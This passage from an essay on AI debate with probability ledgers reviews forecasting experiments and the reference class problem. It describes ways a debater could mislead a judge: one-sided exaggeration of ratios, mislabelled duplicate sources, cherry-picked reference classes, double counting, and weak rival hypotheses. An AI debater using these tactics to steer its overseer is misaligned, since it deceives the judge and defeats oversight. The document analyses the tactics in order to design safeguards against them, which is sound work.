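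PIP also differed from the other systems in bias. In scenarios that left the other systems at their starting odds of 5 to 1 for peace, the fitted lines put PIP between 12 to 1 and 36 to 1. Edwards could not tell which system was biased. If it was PIP, a lean of 1.5% to 3.3% in each of 60 ratios would be enough to produce the gap. A judge in a debate would be unlikely to notice a lean that small in any one ratio.

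### Trials with a known answer

Smaller experiments were able to compare the estimates with correct odds. In a laboratory task that Lawrence Phillips ran for his doctorate, multiplied ratios came far closer to the correct odds than directly stated odds did. The multiplied ratios were sometimes slightly more extreme than the correct odds and sometimes slightly less.

Eils, Seaver and Edwards (1977), in *Developing the Technology of Probabilistic Inference*, ran a cleaner version. They showed students sticks painted partly yellow and partly blue and asked whether the sticks came from a mostly yellow population or a mostly blue one. The lengths of yellow followed known distributions, so the researchers could calculate the right answer for every stick. In the larger of two experiments, 90 students judged sequences of four sticks. Some gave a ratio for each stick separately, and others stated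 their cumulative certainty after each new stick.

The researchers again fitted slopes on a log scale, but this time against the correct odds, so a slope of 1 was perfect. The average slope was 1.359 for the separate ratios and 0.365 for the cumulative judgements. If the evidence was really worth 100 to 1, it would come out as about 520 to 1 and 5 to 1 respectively. The multiplied ratios are closer to the correct odds on a log scale, but in this task multiplication replaced serious underconfidence with milder overconfidence.

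A third group stated their average certainty per stick, which the researchers multiplied by the number of sticks. The slope for this group was 1.366, almost the same as for separate ratios. These students still judged several sticks together, but they no longer had to give an extreme total, and people may also find averaging more natural than multiplying. The errors in cumulative judgements may therefore come more from the kind of number people have to give than from looking at all the evidence together.

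The method did not outperform direct estimates in every early trial. Edwards cites a 1963 study at the System Development Corporation in which people inferred an enemy's target from bomb impacts. Multiplying estimated likelihoods beat direct estimates in a simple version of the task but did slightly worse in a more complicated one, apparently because participants replaced the intended model with a much simpler one of their own. Edwards also expected PIP's advantage to shrink when later reports built on earlier ones, as they usually do in a crisis. His own reports were deliberately unrelated, which suits a method that treats each one separately. According to Edwards, two groups testing Bayesian systems for anti-submarine warfare had highly favourable results, but the details were classified, so outsiders could not check them.

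### Hiding the running total

Edwards suspected that people who could see the current odds would adjust their ratios until the odds reached the value they wanted. He tested this by retraining 11 of the original students to use PIP. Six saw the current odds, and five saw only the effect of the current report. On nine scenarios, the group that saw the odds moved its log odds 0.647 times as far as the other group did.

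Eleven people is a very small sample. One student in the group that saw the total was also erratic: his answers to a practice scenario barely correlated with his earlier answers to it (0.119), and he supplied most of his group's large ratios. However, excluding him would have made the difference bigger. There was again no true answer, but in this case the influence is itself evidence of a mistake, because the strength of a new report doesn't depend on the odds so far when the reports are unrelated.

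In a debate, the judge should therefore settle all the disputed entries before seeing either ledger's posterior. The organisers could hide the last two rows of the bank's ledger, which give the posterior odds and the probability of fraud. A judge could still multiply four entries in her head, but with 20 entries she would find it much harder to adjust her rulings to get the result she wants.

### Separate likelihoods from a language model

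Chen and colleagues' forecasting method, LEAP, applies Edwards's division of labour to language models. In line with his advice about the running total, the model is never shown the current odds. They compared LEAP with holistic prediction on 347 tasks, 157 of them forecasting questions and the rest research questions with a known answer. Accuracy was higher with LEAP for all five models, by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points.

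Holistic prediction was often too confident. On a question about identifying a cathedral from several clues, it gave 85% to Christ Church, which was wrong, while LEAP gave 54% to the right answer, St Canice's. When LEAP had no usable evidence about the date of a piece of writing, it gave each of the four options 25%, while holistic prediction gave 63% to a wrong one.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers changed one component at a time on a subset of 60 tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini. The main score runs from 0 to 1. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and how often such answers are right.

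| Method | Main score (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic prediction | 0.651 | 0.184 |
| Holistic prediction with LEAP's prior, average of two answers | 0.674 | 0.147 |
| Linear opinion pool (averages probabilities) | 0.681 | 0.112 |
| LEAP without a prior | 0.643 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.709 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated questions | 0.714 | 0.122 |
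| Full LEAP | 0.728 | 0.088 |

The second row is the fairest comparison because holistic prediction there has the same prior as LEAP and about as much computation. Those two advantages account for just over a third of the fall in calibration error, from 0.184 to 0.147. The rest, from 0.147 to 0.088, comes from how LEAP handles the evidence. Averaging probabilities instead of multiplying likelihoods reduces the error to 0.112, so multiplication may contribute only a small part.

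Without a prior, LEAP scores 0.008 below holistic prediction on the main measure. That is only about half a task out of 60, so it is safer to conclude that LEAP loses its lead than that it becomes worse. But its calibration error becomes clearly higher, at 0.213. Multiplying likelihoods from a poor starting point can evidently produce confident mistakes.

Grouping by source matters almost as much for calibration. Several web pages may repeat one report, and multiplying their ratios would count that report several times, so LEAP keeps one item from each group. This lowers the average number of items per task only from 5.12 to 4.37, yet without it the calibration error rises from 0.088 to 0.158. Keeping only one item per website reduced the error slightly further, to 0.080, but it also discarded useful evidence, and the main score fell to 0.719.

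The researchers also varied the weight of all the evidence at once. Doubling the weight on the log scale is equivalent to squaring every likelihood ratio, which would double "efficiency" by Edwards's definition. On these tasks, which had correct answers, doubling the weight lowered the main score slightly, to 0.721, and raised calibration error to 0.109. Halving the weight did similarly little harm. The method therefore still works fairly well when the ratios are all too strong or all too weak. A debater's exaggeration is different because it strengthens only the evidence on one side.

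LEAP applies Bayes' rule with preset values and limits, rather than relying only on numbers the model states. On questions where several options can be correct, it converts strong support for an option into probabilities of 85% and 15%, a ratio of 5.7, and caps how much one item of evidence can contribute. It may also apply a discount when several items favour the same answer. For numerical questions with a prior drawn from data, LEAP rejects any item that implies a value more than four standard deviations from the prior. In a forecast of Apple's share price, this rule removed an analyst's long-term target of $190, which the model had wrongly treated as an estimate of the next day's high. Chen and colleagues fixed all these settings before the final tests, and similar settings would need to be agreed before a debate.

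### A modelled base rate and a few adjustments

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on events that had not yet happened. Its system, AuditForecast, has a language model calculate a base probability, preferably from a quantitative model. It then looks for recent developments that the calculation leaves out, assigns each a factor that multiplies the odds, and combines the factors by formula. The language model must merge factors that share a cause.

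One question was whether Apple shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. From the latest price and typical daily movements, AuditForecast calculated a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. It then multiplied these odds by 0.85 for weak stock futures, 0.78 for the share's repeated failure to stay above $300, and 1.12 for Apple's strong results and share buyback. This gave final odds of 0.229, a probability of 19%. Three research agents that wrote long reports and then stated a probability gave 75%, 45% and 43%. The shares closed below $300.

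The full test included 831 questions for two of the models and 709 for the third. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The baseline was an agent that used the same model and could also search the web, but weighed the evidence in prose. The table shows the results on two prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

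| Market and model | Agent weighing evidence in prose | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, GPT-5.4 | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| Polymarket, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.139 | 0.149 | 0.127 |
| Polymarket, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.142 |
| Kalshi, GPT-5.4 | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| Kalshi, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| Kalshi, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.170 | 0.117 | 0.128 |

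AuditForecast beat the agent in all six rows and the market price in four. These results don't isolate the effect of multiplication, because AuditForecast also changed how the model searched and made it calculate a base rate. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098 and the factors improved this only to 0.094, so most of the accuracy on those questions came from the prior.

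A smaller test on 37 events varied only the last step. Multiplying the factors gave a Brier score of 0.076, adding and subtracting percentage points gave 0.081, and having the model read the same factors and choose the final probability itself gave 0.082. Multiplication was best, but the differences are small for so few events. Skipping the check for factors with a common cause also worsened the score to 0.082, so that check mattered about as much as the choice of formula.

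Because AuditForecast records every factor, Cao and colleagues could look for the source of its errors. For a set of stock forecasts by GPT-5.4, they had a language model reconstruct what happened afterward and compare it with the listed factors. It judged that 73% of the factors pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. Factors were much more often too strong than too weak. The forecaster listed 74% of the relevant factors available to it. In forecasts for 22 April, for example, the forecaster often read about a ceasefire involving Iran that was lifting the whole market, but listed it only about half the time.

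These percentages may be unreliable because the judge knew the outcome. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 will often appear before an event that doesn't happen, and a reviewer with hindsight may mark it as pointing the wrong way even though the ratio was correct. The pattern of overstatement is still interesting because nobody had rewarded the model for exaggerating, and it fits the result with the painted sticks, where separate ratios were too extreme.

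### Designs that keep some holistic judgement

*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) derives the separate numbers from holistic judgements. To decide whether a site suits a charging station, for example, a language model first lists relevant factors, such as accessibility. It then gives a rough verdict, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", on 128 complete combinations of factors. An algorithm finds the weights for the individual factors that best reproduce those verdicts, and a formula applies the weights to new cases. The resulting estimates agreed with human judgements on 30% more cases than the model's direct estimates did.

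Agreement with people doesn't guarantee accuracy. BIRD also makes the risky assumptions that the factors are independent and that the prior is 50%. That prior may be harmless for a choice between two reasonable options, but in the bank example it would reproduce base-rate neglect exactly.

The best evidence for holistic updating comes from Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. His Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster searches the web in up to ten steps. After each step, it writes down a probability, the main evidence on both sides and any open questions. Despite the forecaster's name, the language model states each new probability directly instead of calculating it with Bayes' rule. Murphy also tried a version in which the model estimated likelihoods and a formula combined them, but it was less accurate.

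Keeping a written record helped two models even without the formula. Murphy scored 400 forecasts on a scale where always saying 50% earns 50 points and perfect forecasts earn 100. The record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 70.2 to 73.2 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 70.3 to 72.3, but had no measurable effect on GPT-5.4's. Some of the benefit that people attribute to explicit ratios may therefore come from making the forecaster list the evidence on both sides.

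Filbry and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a guessing game in which a model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. Reasoning models did about as well when they updated their own probabilities as when a framework fixed much of the calculation for them.

These results don't necessarily contradict LEAP's. Chen and colleagues mostly used small, cheap models and had the holistic version read everything at once, while Murphy's strongest results came from a larger model that revised its opinion step by step. Since a formula probably helps weaker models more, LEAP may be the closer comparison for a debate judge.

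### Estimators with nothing to gain

None of the estimators in these experiments benefited from a wrong answer. Edwards paid his students $2 an hour whatever ratios they gave, and nobody rewarded the language models for making one outcome look more probable. But debaters are rewarded for winning, so their errors accumulate differently.

Suppose a ledger has ten likelihood ratios and each is wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are honest mistakes, equally likely to be too high or too low, many of them cancel, and the typical error in the posterior odds is a factor of 1.5 to the power of √10, or about 3.6. If all ten errors favour the same side, the factor is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. The opponent will exaggerate in the other direction, but the two sets of exaggerations cancel only if the judge yields equally to both debaters.

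The safeguards also rely on honest estimators. LEAP queries the model about each item several times and gives less weight to answers that vary. This helps with random error, but a debater can repeat the same exaggeration every time. The model also labels the source of each item so that the program can group duplicates, but a debater with three copies of one report would have an incentive to label them as three separate sources.

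## Choosing the prior and its reference class

Much of the accuracy in the forecasting experiments came from a good prior. A debater can bias the prior without misstating any frequency, because the same payment belongs to many groups with different fraud rates.

### One payment, many classes

The reference class problem arises when a case belongs to several classes and the outcome's frequency differs between them. Probability theory limits how those frequencies can relate to each other, but it doesn't determine which one to use as the prior.

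Suppose the payment in the bank example is a first-time transfer abroad by a customer of ten years' standing, and the bank's automatic filter has flagged it. All four of these starting odds could be correct:

| Reference class | Odds of fraud in the class | Odds after multiplying by 20, 5 and 3 | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments by customers of ten years' standing | 1 to 5,000 | 0.06 | 6% |
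| All payments | 1 to 1,000 | 0.3 | 23% |
| First-time transfers abroad | 1 to 100 | 3 | 75% |
| Payments flagged by the filter | 1 to 25 | 12 | 92% |

The likelihood ratios are the same in every row, so the choice of class alone moves the result from 6% to 92%.

Philosophers once treated the reference class problem mainly as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens and so have to specify the group of cases they are counting over. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations have their own versions of it. The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, and the count depends on how the possibilities are divided. The logical interpretation measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, so the probability depends on which evidence is included. The propensity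 interpretation treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so the probability depends on what counts as part of the set-up.

Subjectivists, who treat probability as a person's degree of belief, can avoid choosing a reference class if they require only that beliefs be consistent with each other. But this allows almost any prior, and Hájek objects that such a theory doesn't explain why anyone should be guided by the number. If subjectivists also require beliefs to follow known frequencies, they have to choose a class. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that, in predictions for individuals, calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open which facts should constrain it. A debater who defends a prior as "just my estimate" therefore still needs to give the judge a reason for it.

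Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, the payment has no single probability of fraud, only a probability given that it is a transfer abroad, another given that the filter flagged it, and so on, so there is no puzzle about which number is the real one. He concedes that this doesn't settle which condition to use when someone has to act, and the judge still has to make that choice.

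### The narrowest class with reliable data

The usual answer comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem and recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts this with the correction that only relevant features should narrow the class. A feature is relevant if it carries some information about the outcome. Splitting payments by the customer's house number would leave less data in each class without changing the rate of fraud. Franklin's ideal class contains the cases that share every relevant feature with the one in question.

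That class is often tiny. Cheng (2009) points out in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* that using everything known about a person leaves a class of one, which supports no statistics. The data become too thin to trust long before that point. Suppose a debater narrows the class until it holds 26 past payments, one of them fraudulent. The odds are 1 to 25, the same as for the filter, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate of fraud runs from about 0.1% to 20%, which means odds between about 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 4. Reichenbach's rule sets no standard for how reliable the statistics have to be, so each debater can stop narrowing at the class that suits them.

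The rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Franklin quotes an old example about Jones, who is a Texan and a philosopher. If 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers, how likely is Jones to be a millionaire? Franklin calls this problem unsolved. Thorn says in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that most philosophers think no inference is possible in such a case, and he argues against that view.

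The bank has the same difficulty with flagged payments and first-time transfers abroad. Compared with all payments, being a first-time transfer abroad multiplies the odds of fraud by 10, and being flagged multiplies them by 40. If the two features are conditionally independent, the odds for a payment with both are 10 × 40 / 1,000, or 0.4. If every flagged payment is a first-time transfer abroad, knowing that a flagged payment is one adds nothing, and the odds stay at 40 / 1,000, or 0.04. The bank's figures for the two separate classes are consistent with both answers, which differ by a factor of ten.

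### Counting a feature twice

The 92% in the table comes from a simpler trick. The debater arguing for fraud starts from the flagged payments, where the odds of fraud really are 1 to 25, then multiplies by the ratios for the device, the location and the amount. Together these ratios multiply the odds by 300, which gives 300 to 25, or 12 to 1. The opponent should ask why the filter flagged the payment.

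Suppose payments are flagged exactly when they come from both a new device and an unfamiliar location. Every payment in the class then has both signs, whether honest or fraudulent, so the likelihood ratios for the device and the location are both 1 within this class. Only the amount still changes the odds, and the correct odds of fraud are 3 / 25, or 0.12, a probability of 10.7%.

The general rule follows from Bayes' rule. Let F be the feature that defines the narrower class, and E the remaining evidence:

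posterior odds = odds in the broad class × ratio of F × ratio of E given F

The first two terms on the right, multiplied together, are the odds in the narrower class:

odds in the narrow class = odds in the broad class × ratio of F

A debater can therefore list F as evidence or build it into the class and get the same posterior. This holds only if a debater who builds F into the class also removes it from the list of evidence and measures every remaining ratio inside the class. Even an item that has nothing to do with the filter may need a new ratio. For instance, unusual amounts may be so common among first-time transfers abroad that a ratio of 3, measured across all payments, falls to nearly 1.

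When two debaters propose different classes, one inside the other, the opponent can demand a check that comes from rearranging the second equation. The odds in the narrow class divided by the odds in the broad class must equal the likelihood ratio of the feature that separates them. Here that ratio is (1 / 25) / (1 / 1,000), or 40. The debater who wants to start from the flagged payments must show that the filter flags fraudulent payments at 40 times the rate it flags honest ones, and then say which entries in the ledger the 40 replaces. The figure is right if, for example, the filter flags 300 of every 1,000 fraudulent payments (30%) and 7,500 of every 1,000,000 honest ones (0.75%).

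The same check reveals a mistake in the original ledger, which gave the device and the location a combined likelihood ratio of 20 × 5 = 100. A filter that flags exactly the payments with both signs has a likelihood ratio of only 40. If the signs were independent among honest payments, 3,000 in every million would show both (1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.1). The filter flagged 7,500 of them per million, perhaps because many customers replace a lost phone while travelling. Once the device has been counted, the location's likelihood ratio is therefore 2, not 5. With this correction, starting from all payments again gives odds of 20 × 2 × 3 / 1,000 = 0.12.

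Alternatively, the original ratios may have been right, and the filter may also flag some payments with only one of the signs. A payment with both signs would then be more suspicious than the average flagged payment by a factor of 100 / 40, or 2.5. The posterior odds would be 2.5 × 3 / 25, or 0.3, which corresponds to the original probability of 23%. Neither explanation leads to 92%, and the bank can use its records to distinguish between them.

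The opponent doesn't need to know how the filter works, which matters if it is a machine-learning model that nobody can easily explain. The opponent can instead take past flagged payments and compare the share of fraudulent ones that came from a new device with the share of honest ones that did. If the shares are equal, the reference class already accounts for the new device, so it is no further evidence of fraud.

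### What the records cannot settle

The linking ratio's reliability depends on the data used to estimate it. For the class of 26 payments with one fraud, the estimate is again 40, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 to about 240. Any debater, honest or dishonest, could defend almost any figure in that range.

Debaters can also exploit sparse classes by searching through many of them for one that happens to contain fraud. If fraud occurs at random at the overall rate, a class of 26 payments has about a 2.6% chance of containing at least one fraudulent payment. A debater who tries a hundred separate classes of that size has about a 93% chance of finding one that does. The judge sees only that class, along with a plausible explanation of why payments to furniture shops on Sunday evenings are risky. Organisers could require debaters to disclose every class they tried, or to confirm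 the rate on payments they haven't yet seen.

Large classes can also mislead, because records count only the fraud that somebody noticed. If bank staff call the customer about every flagged payment, they will find most of the fraud in that group, but some of the fraud among unflagged payments will be recorded as honest. This makes the filter look more informative than it is. If staff find all the flagged fraud but only half of the rest, adding the missing cases lowers the linking ratio from 40 to about 24.

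Some reference classes have no definite boundary. Franklin gives the example of valuing a house from the prices of "similar" houses, where someone has to decide whether similarity means age, size or number of bathrooms. A debater who proposes the class "payments like this one" is just as free to decide what "like" means, and the opponent can't count the payments in that class if nobody has defined which ones belong.

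In an unprecedented case, there may be nothing to count. Suppose an AI assistant ordered the payment on the customer's behalf, and the bank has never seen this before. One debater compares it to payments by a human bookkeeper, which are rarely fraudulent, and the other to payments by unknown software, which often are. No records show which class the assistant resembles more, so the judge has to decide which analogy is better. Questions about one-off events, such as the origin of COVID-19, raise the same difficulty.

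Choosing a reference class is easier when cases repeat. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistics can't solve the problem for one individual, but that scale reduces it for models that assign probabilities to many. When two models disagree about many people, their outcomes can show that at least one of the models is wrong and help to improve it. A bank could apply both debaters' reference classes to last year's payments and check the outcomes only where the two probabilities were very different. If one class implies 4% and the other 0.5%, a few thousand such payments should be enough to show which is closer.

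### How the courts dealt with Charles Shonubi

Opposing lawyers have long argued over reference classes in court. The best-known example began in December 1991, when customs officers at Kennedy Airport in New York arrested Charles Shonubi, who had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. The evidence suggested he had made seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total weight, so the judge had to estimate how much he had carried before. Estimating that quantity, like setting a prior probability, required choosing which cases to compare him with.

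The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, first multiplied the 427.4 grams from Shonubi's last trip by eight to get 3,419.2 grams. Cardamone (1993) rejected this on appeal in *United States v. Shonubi* because there was no proof that Shonubi had carried the same amount each time.

When *United States v. Shonubi* came back to court, the government's expert obtained the weights of heroin seized from 117 other Nigerian swallowers arrested at the airport during the period of Shonubi's trips (Weinstein, 1995). A computer picked seven of these weights at random, added them up and repeated this 100,000 times. The expert concluded there was a 99% chance that Shonubi had carried more than 2,090 grams on the seven earlier trips.

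The defence expert accepted the calculation but not its application to Shonubi. The data showed how loads differed between smugglers, not how one smuggler's load changed as he gained practice. Smugglers with large loads might also be caught more often, in which case a reference class of caught smugglers would give too high an average.

The court had also appointed a panel of two experts. One filled 103 balloons with powdered sugar, considered what swallowing them would take, and concluded that nobody was likely to manage it on the first attempt. The panel therefore tried assuming that Shonubi had started with 42 grams, the lightest load in the records, and gradually increased it. This gave a total of 1,479 or 1,930 grams for all eight trips, depending on how fast he learned. But the panel denied that any single probability distribution was correct for him. It thought the decision to use a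 reference class depended on whether the arguments for it seemed reasonable.

Weinstein didn't have to choose between these figures, because even the panel's lowest estimate fell within the relevant penalty band of 1,000 to 3,000 grams. Debate organisers can likewise compute the posterior for every class that passes the check, and ask the judge to choose a class only if the choice would change the decision. If the bank blocks a payment only when the probability of fraud is above 50%, posteriors of 10.7% and 23% lead to the same decision.

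The appeals court rejected the sentence a second time. In *United States v. Shonubi*, Newman (1997) held that the law required evidence about what Shonubi himself had done, such as his own records or admissions, and that data on 117 other people did not qualify. The court sent the case back for a sentence based on the 427.4 grams, and Weinstein then reduced the sentence, according to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997).

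In the ruling, Newman allowed that the other smugglers' records arguably gave some basis for an estimate, but he was troubled by punishing a man for uncharged conduct exactly as if a jury had convicted him of it. Organisers of an AI debate that uses priors have already chosen to learn from other cases, but they may still want to require evidence about the individual when a wrong answer would be unjust as well as inaccurate.

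### Choosing the better of two classes

Allen and Pardo (2007), in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence*, doubt that formal models can explain much about the value of evidence in court. Their examples include attempts to put numbers on carpet fibres, infidelity, DNA matches and evidence about a witness's character. Cheng quotes them as saying that the choice of reference class will be "the subject of argument and, ultimately, judgment". The objection applies to likelihood ratios as well as priors, since the chance that a random person matches a DNA profile depends on which population that person comes from. If Allen and Pardo are right, a judge using a ledger still has to exercise holistic judgement in choosing the reference classes, before calculating anything.

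*The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) concedes that the problem arises everywhere but denies that it makes formal analysis useless. It argues that a witness can select a class and the court can use it to assess an inference, so mathematical models need not assume that each item of evidence has one correct class that can be found without judgement. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but a witness who selects a class in order to win needs closer supervision than one who doesn't.

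Cheng offers courts a more rigorous way to choose a reference class. In his example, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and must show that the spill doubled her risk. To make her background risk look small, she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes. Both sides propose plausible classes because a jury would see through an absurd one, so intuition is little help in choosing between them.

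Cheng treats the choice of reference class as a problem of model selection, the branch of statistics that weighs how well a model fits the data against how complicated it is. A class can be so broad that it leaves out useful information, or so narrow that chance variation looks like a pattern. Statisticians can't identify the best of all possible models, but Cheng argues that a court only has to decide which of the two classes in front of it is better. A debate judge likewise only has to compare the classes the two debaters propose.

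One such method is Akaike's Information Criterion, which gives each model a score of 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of rates the model estimates and L is the probability it gives to the actual records. A lower score is better. For the class of 26 payments with one fraud, a separate rate improves the fit by 5.4 points and adds a penalty of 2 points, so the narrow class scores better. The Bayesian Information Criterion, a common alternative, adds a penalty for each rate equal to the natural logarithm of the number of cases. With about a million payments, that penalty is 13.8 points, so the broad class scores better. Organisers would have to fix the criterion before the debate, or the debaters would argue about which one to use. Neither score corrects for the hundred other classes a debater may have tried first.

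Choosing the better class also does not prevent double counting. The flagged payments are a more informative class than all payments, and either criterion would select them given enough data. The 92% is wrong because the debater left the device and the location in the ledger after choosing that class. Cheng's method therefore also needs the linking check.

### Who should set the prior

Averaging the rates of the proposed classes has no good justification when one class lies inside the other. Once the judge knows that the filter flagged the payment, the rate for all payments is just an estimate that uses less information. Averaging the final answers isn't safe either. If an honest ledger gives 10.7% and one that counts the device and the location twice gives 92.3%, the average is 51.5%, enough for a bank with a 50% threshold to block the payment. Averaging also fails for overlapping classes,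 because two features that each raise the odds of fraud can raise them further in combination. Flagged first-time transfers abroad, for example, have odds of 0.4, which no average of the two classes' odds, 1 to 100 and 1 to 25, can reach.

A third party with no stake in the result could choose the reference class, as the court's panel tried to do for Shonubi. This removes the incentive to pick a favourable class, but the choice still requires judgement, since the panel produced several estimates and declined to call any of them correct. In an AI debate, the third party might be another model, which could share the debaters' errors if it was trained on similar data. Its choice should be open to objection like any other entry.

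The judge could instead fix the reference class before hearing any evidence. Neither debater could then tailor the prior to the facts of the case, though whoever words the question may still influence the choice. However, the judge would be choosing when they know least. A broad class with good records, such as all payments, makes this less risky, because the debaters can still add a relevant feature it leaves out to the ledger, with its own likelihood ratio.

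The one advantage of a narrow class is that it measures its features together. The count of flagged payments already includes customers who replace their phones while travelling, whereas separate ratios for the device and the location did not account for them. A sensible default would be to start from the broad class and let a debater move to a narrower one only by stating the linking ratio, showing the counts behind it and deleting the entries it replaces. Every feature left outside the class then needs its own likelihood ratio, which the debaters can dispute.

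## Stating and disputing likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of 20 for the new device combines two claims, that 60% of fraudulent payments come from a new device and that 3% of honest ones do. The ledger should show both percentages, because 2% and 0.1% would also give 20, and the opponent can check each percentage against the records. The percentages also determine the ratio for a familiar device, which is 40% / 97%, or 0.41. A debater who treats a new device as suspicious therefore can't also argue that a familiar one would have been suspicious because careful thieves use the customer's own phone.

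The second percentage has no meaning without a definite rival hypothesis. Forensic scientists face the same requirement when they tell a court how strongly a trace links a suspect to a crime. Under a guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2024), they should compare at least two mutually exclusive propositions, usually one from each side of the case. If nobody can formulate an alternative, they should state that they are not reporting on the value of the findings.

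### Bending a ratio with true statements

A debater can distort a likelihood ratio by describing the evidence more narrowly under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the payment was for $4,870. Unusual amounts make up 30% of fraudulent payments, and payments of exactly $4,870 make up 0.01% of honest ones. Both figures may be correct, but their ratio is 3,000 instead of 3. Unlike the flowers on Edwards's cake, the extra detail lowers only one of the probabilities, so it doesn't cancel out. The organisers can prevent this by having the debaters agree on one description of each item before either gives a percentage.

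The agreed description can still favour one side. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which gives guidance for England and Wales, warns that "gripped" and "throttled" may describe the same action but convey different things to a court. A description can also leave out relevant information. In an example from ENFSI, a scientist finds two rare fibres on a victim that match the suspect's jacket. If the jacket sheds easily, the alleged attack should have left many more, so the match is less incriminating than it sounds.

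A debater can also choose a weak rival hypothesis. Suppose 97.5% of honest payments are routine and 2.5% come from customers who have just replaced their phones. A new device appears in 0.5% of the routine payments and all of the replacement-phone payments, which gives the earlier total of about 3%. If the debater compares fraud with routine payments alone, the likelihood ratio for the new device is 60% / 0.5%, or 120. With the other two ratios unchanged, the odds of fraud against a routine payment are 1.85, which looks like a 65% probability of fraud. The calculation is correct, but it leaves out customers with new phones, the most likely innocent explanation.

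Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, give a general formula that shows where this problem enters. Each hypothesis may cover several scenarios, and each scenario has a weight, which is its probability if that hypothesis is true:

likelihood ratio = sum of (weight × probability of the evidence) over the hypothesis's scenarios / the same sum over the rival's scenarios

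The weights used to calculate a likelihood ratio are themselves priors. If 5% of honest payments came from customers with new phones, instead of 2.5%, the likelihood ratio for the new device would fall from 20 to 11. A debater who wants to dispute the ratio of 20 may therefore have to dispute how often people replace their phones.

ENFSI tells scientists not to choose propositions that maximise the ratio. In its guideline's example, a man accused of sexual assault has the complainant's DNA on his hands and says it came from ordinary social contact. Nobody disputes that the DNA is hers, so the court needs to know how probable that quantity of DNA would be after an assault and after social contact. A scientist who instead compared the hypotheses that the DNA came from her and from a stranger could report an enormous ratio for the wrong question, which could mislead the court.

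The third method is to narrow the hypothesis to fit the data while keeping the old prior, as in the story about the gang. The prior should instead fall by enough to cancel the gain in fit. Suppose the debater arguing for fraud replaces "fraud" with "fraud by someone who uses a new device in an unfamiliar place to send an unusual amount". All three signs then have a probability of 100% under the hypothesis, and their combined ratio rises from 300 to 3,333. With the prior still at 1 to 1,000, the probability of fraud becomes 77%. But only 9% of frauds show all three signs, so the prior odds for the new hypothesis are 0.09 to 1,000. Multiplying these by 3,333 gives odds of 0.3 to 1, the same as for the original hypothesis.

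ENFSI tries to prevent such adjustments through pre-assessment, in which the scientist writes down the possible findings, and how probable each would be under both propositions, before examining the items. In one example, a man allegedly kicked in a double-glazed window, and the scientist expects many fragments from both panes on his clothes if he did. The examination finds two fragments, both matching the same pane. Switching to the question of whether those two fragments came from that pane would be misleading, because the small number and the absence of glass from the other pane are evidence in his favour. Debaters could do the same if the organisers withheld the details of the case until both had committed to their percentages.

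Finally, a debater can list only the evidence that favours its side. Suppose the bank also tracks ten other signs, each present in 20% of fraudulent payments and 4% of honest ones, and this payment shows none of them. The absence of one sign has a ratio of 80% / 96%, or 0.83, which seems too weak to mention. But if the signs are conditionally independent, the ten absences together have a ratio of 0.16, which lowers the probability of fraud from 23% to about 5%.

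Searching many features makes the problem worse. If each of a hundred independent features is odd in 10% of honest payments, almost every honest payment will look odd in at least three ways. The opponent can correct the ledger by adding the features that look ordinary, but only with access to the same records. ENFSI wants the evaluation to cover all results, including those that don't match. Debate organisers could fix the list of features in advance and require an entry for each one.

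### When the debaters name different numbers

Suppose one debater puts a likelihood ratio at 10,000 and the other puts it at 2. If the judge splits the difference, the result depends heavily on the method. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two figures, which is the midpoint on a log scale. The last column shows the results if the second debater says 20 instead.

| Rule | 10,000 against 2 | 10,000 against 20 |
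|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5,001 | 5,010 |
| Arithmetic mean with the two hypotheses swapped, then swapped back | 4 | 40 |
| Geometric mean | 141 | 447 |

The arithmetic mean is a poor choice because the result depends on which hypothesis comes first in the ratio. Claims of 10,000 and 2 have a mean of 5,001. Written as evidence for the rival hypothesis, they become 1/10,000 and 1/2, whose mean is about 1/4, which corresponds to a ratio of about 4 for the original hypothesis. Averaging the original ratios also gives the debater with the lower figure almost no influence, since changing that claim from 2 to zero would only lower the mean to 5,000.

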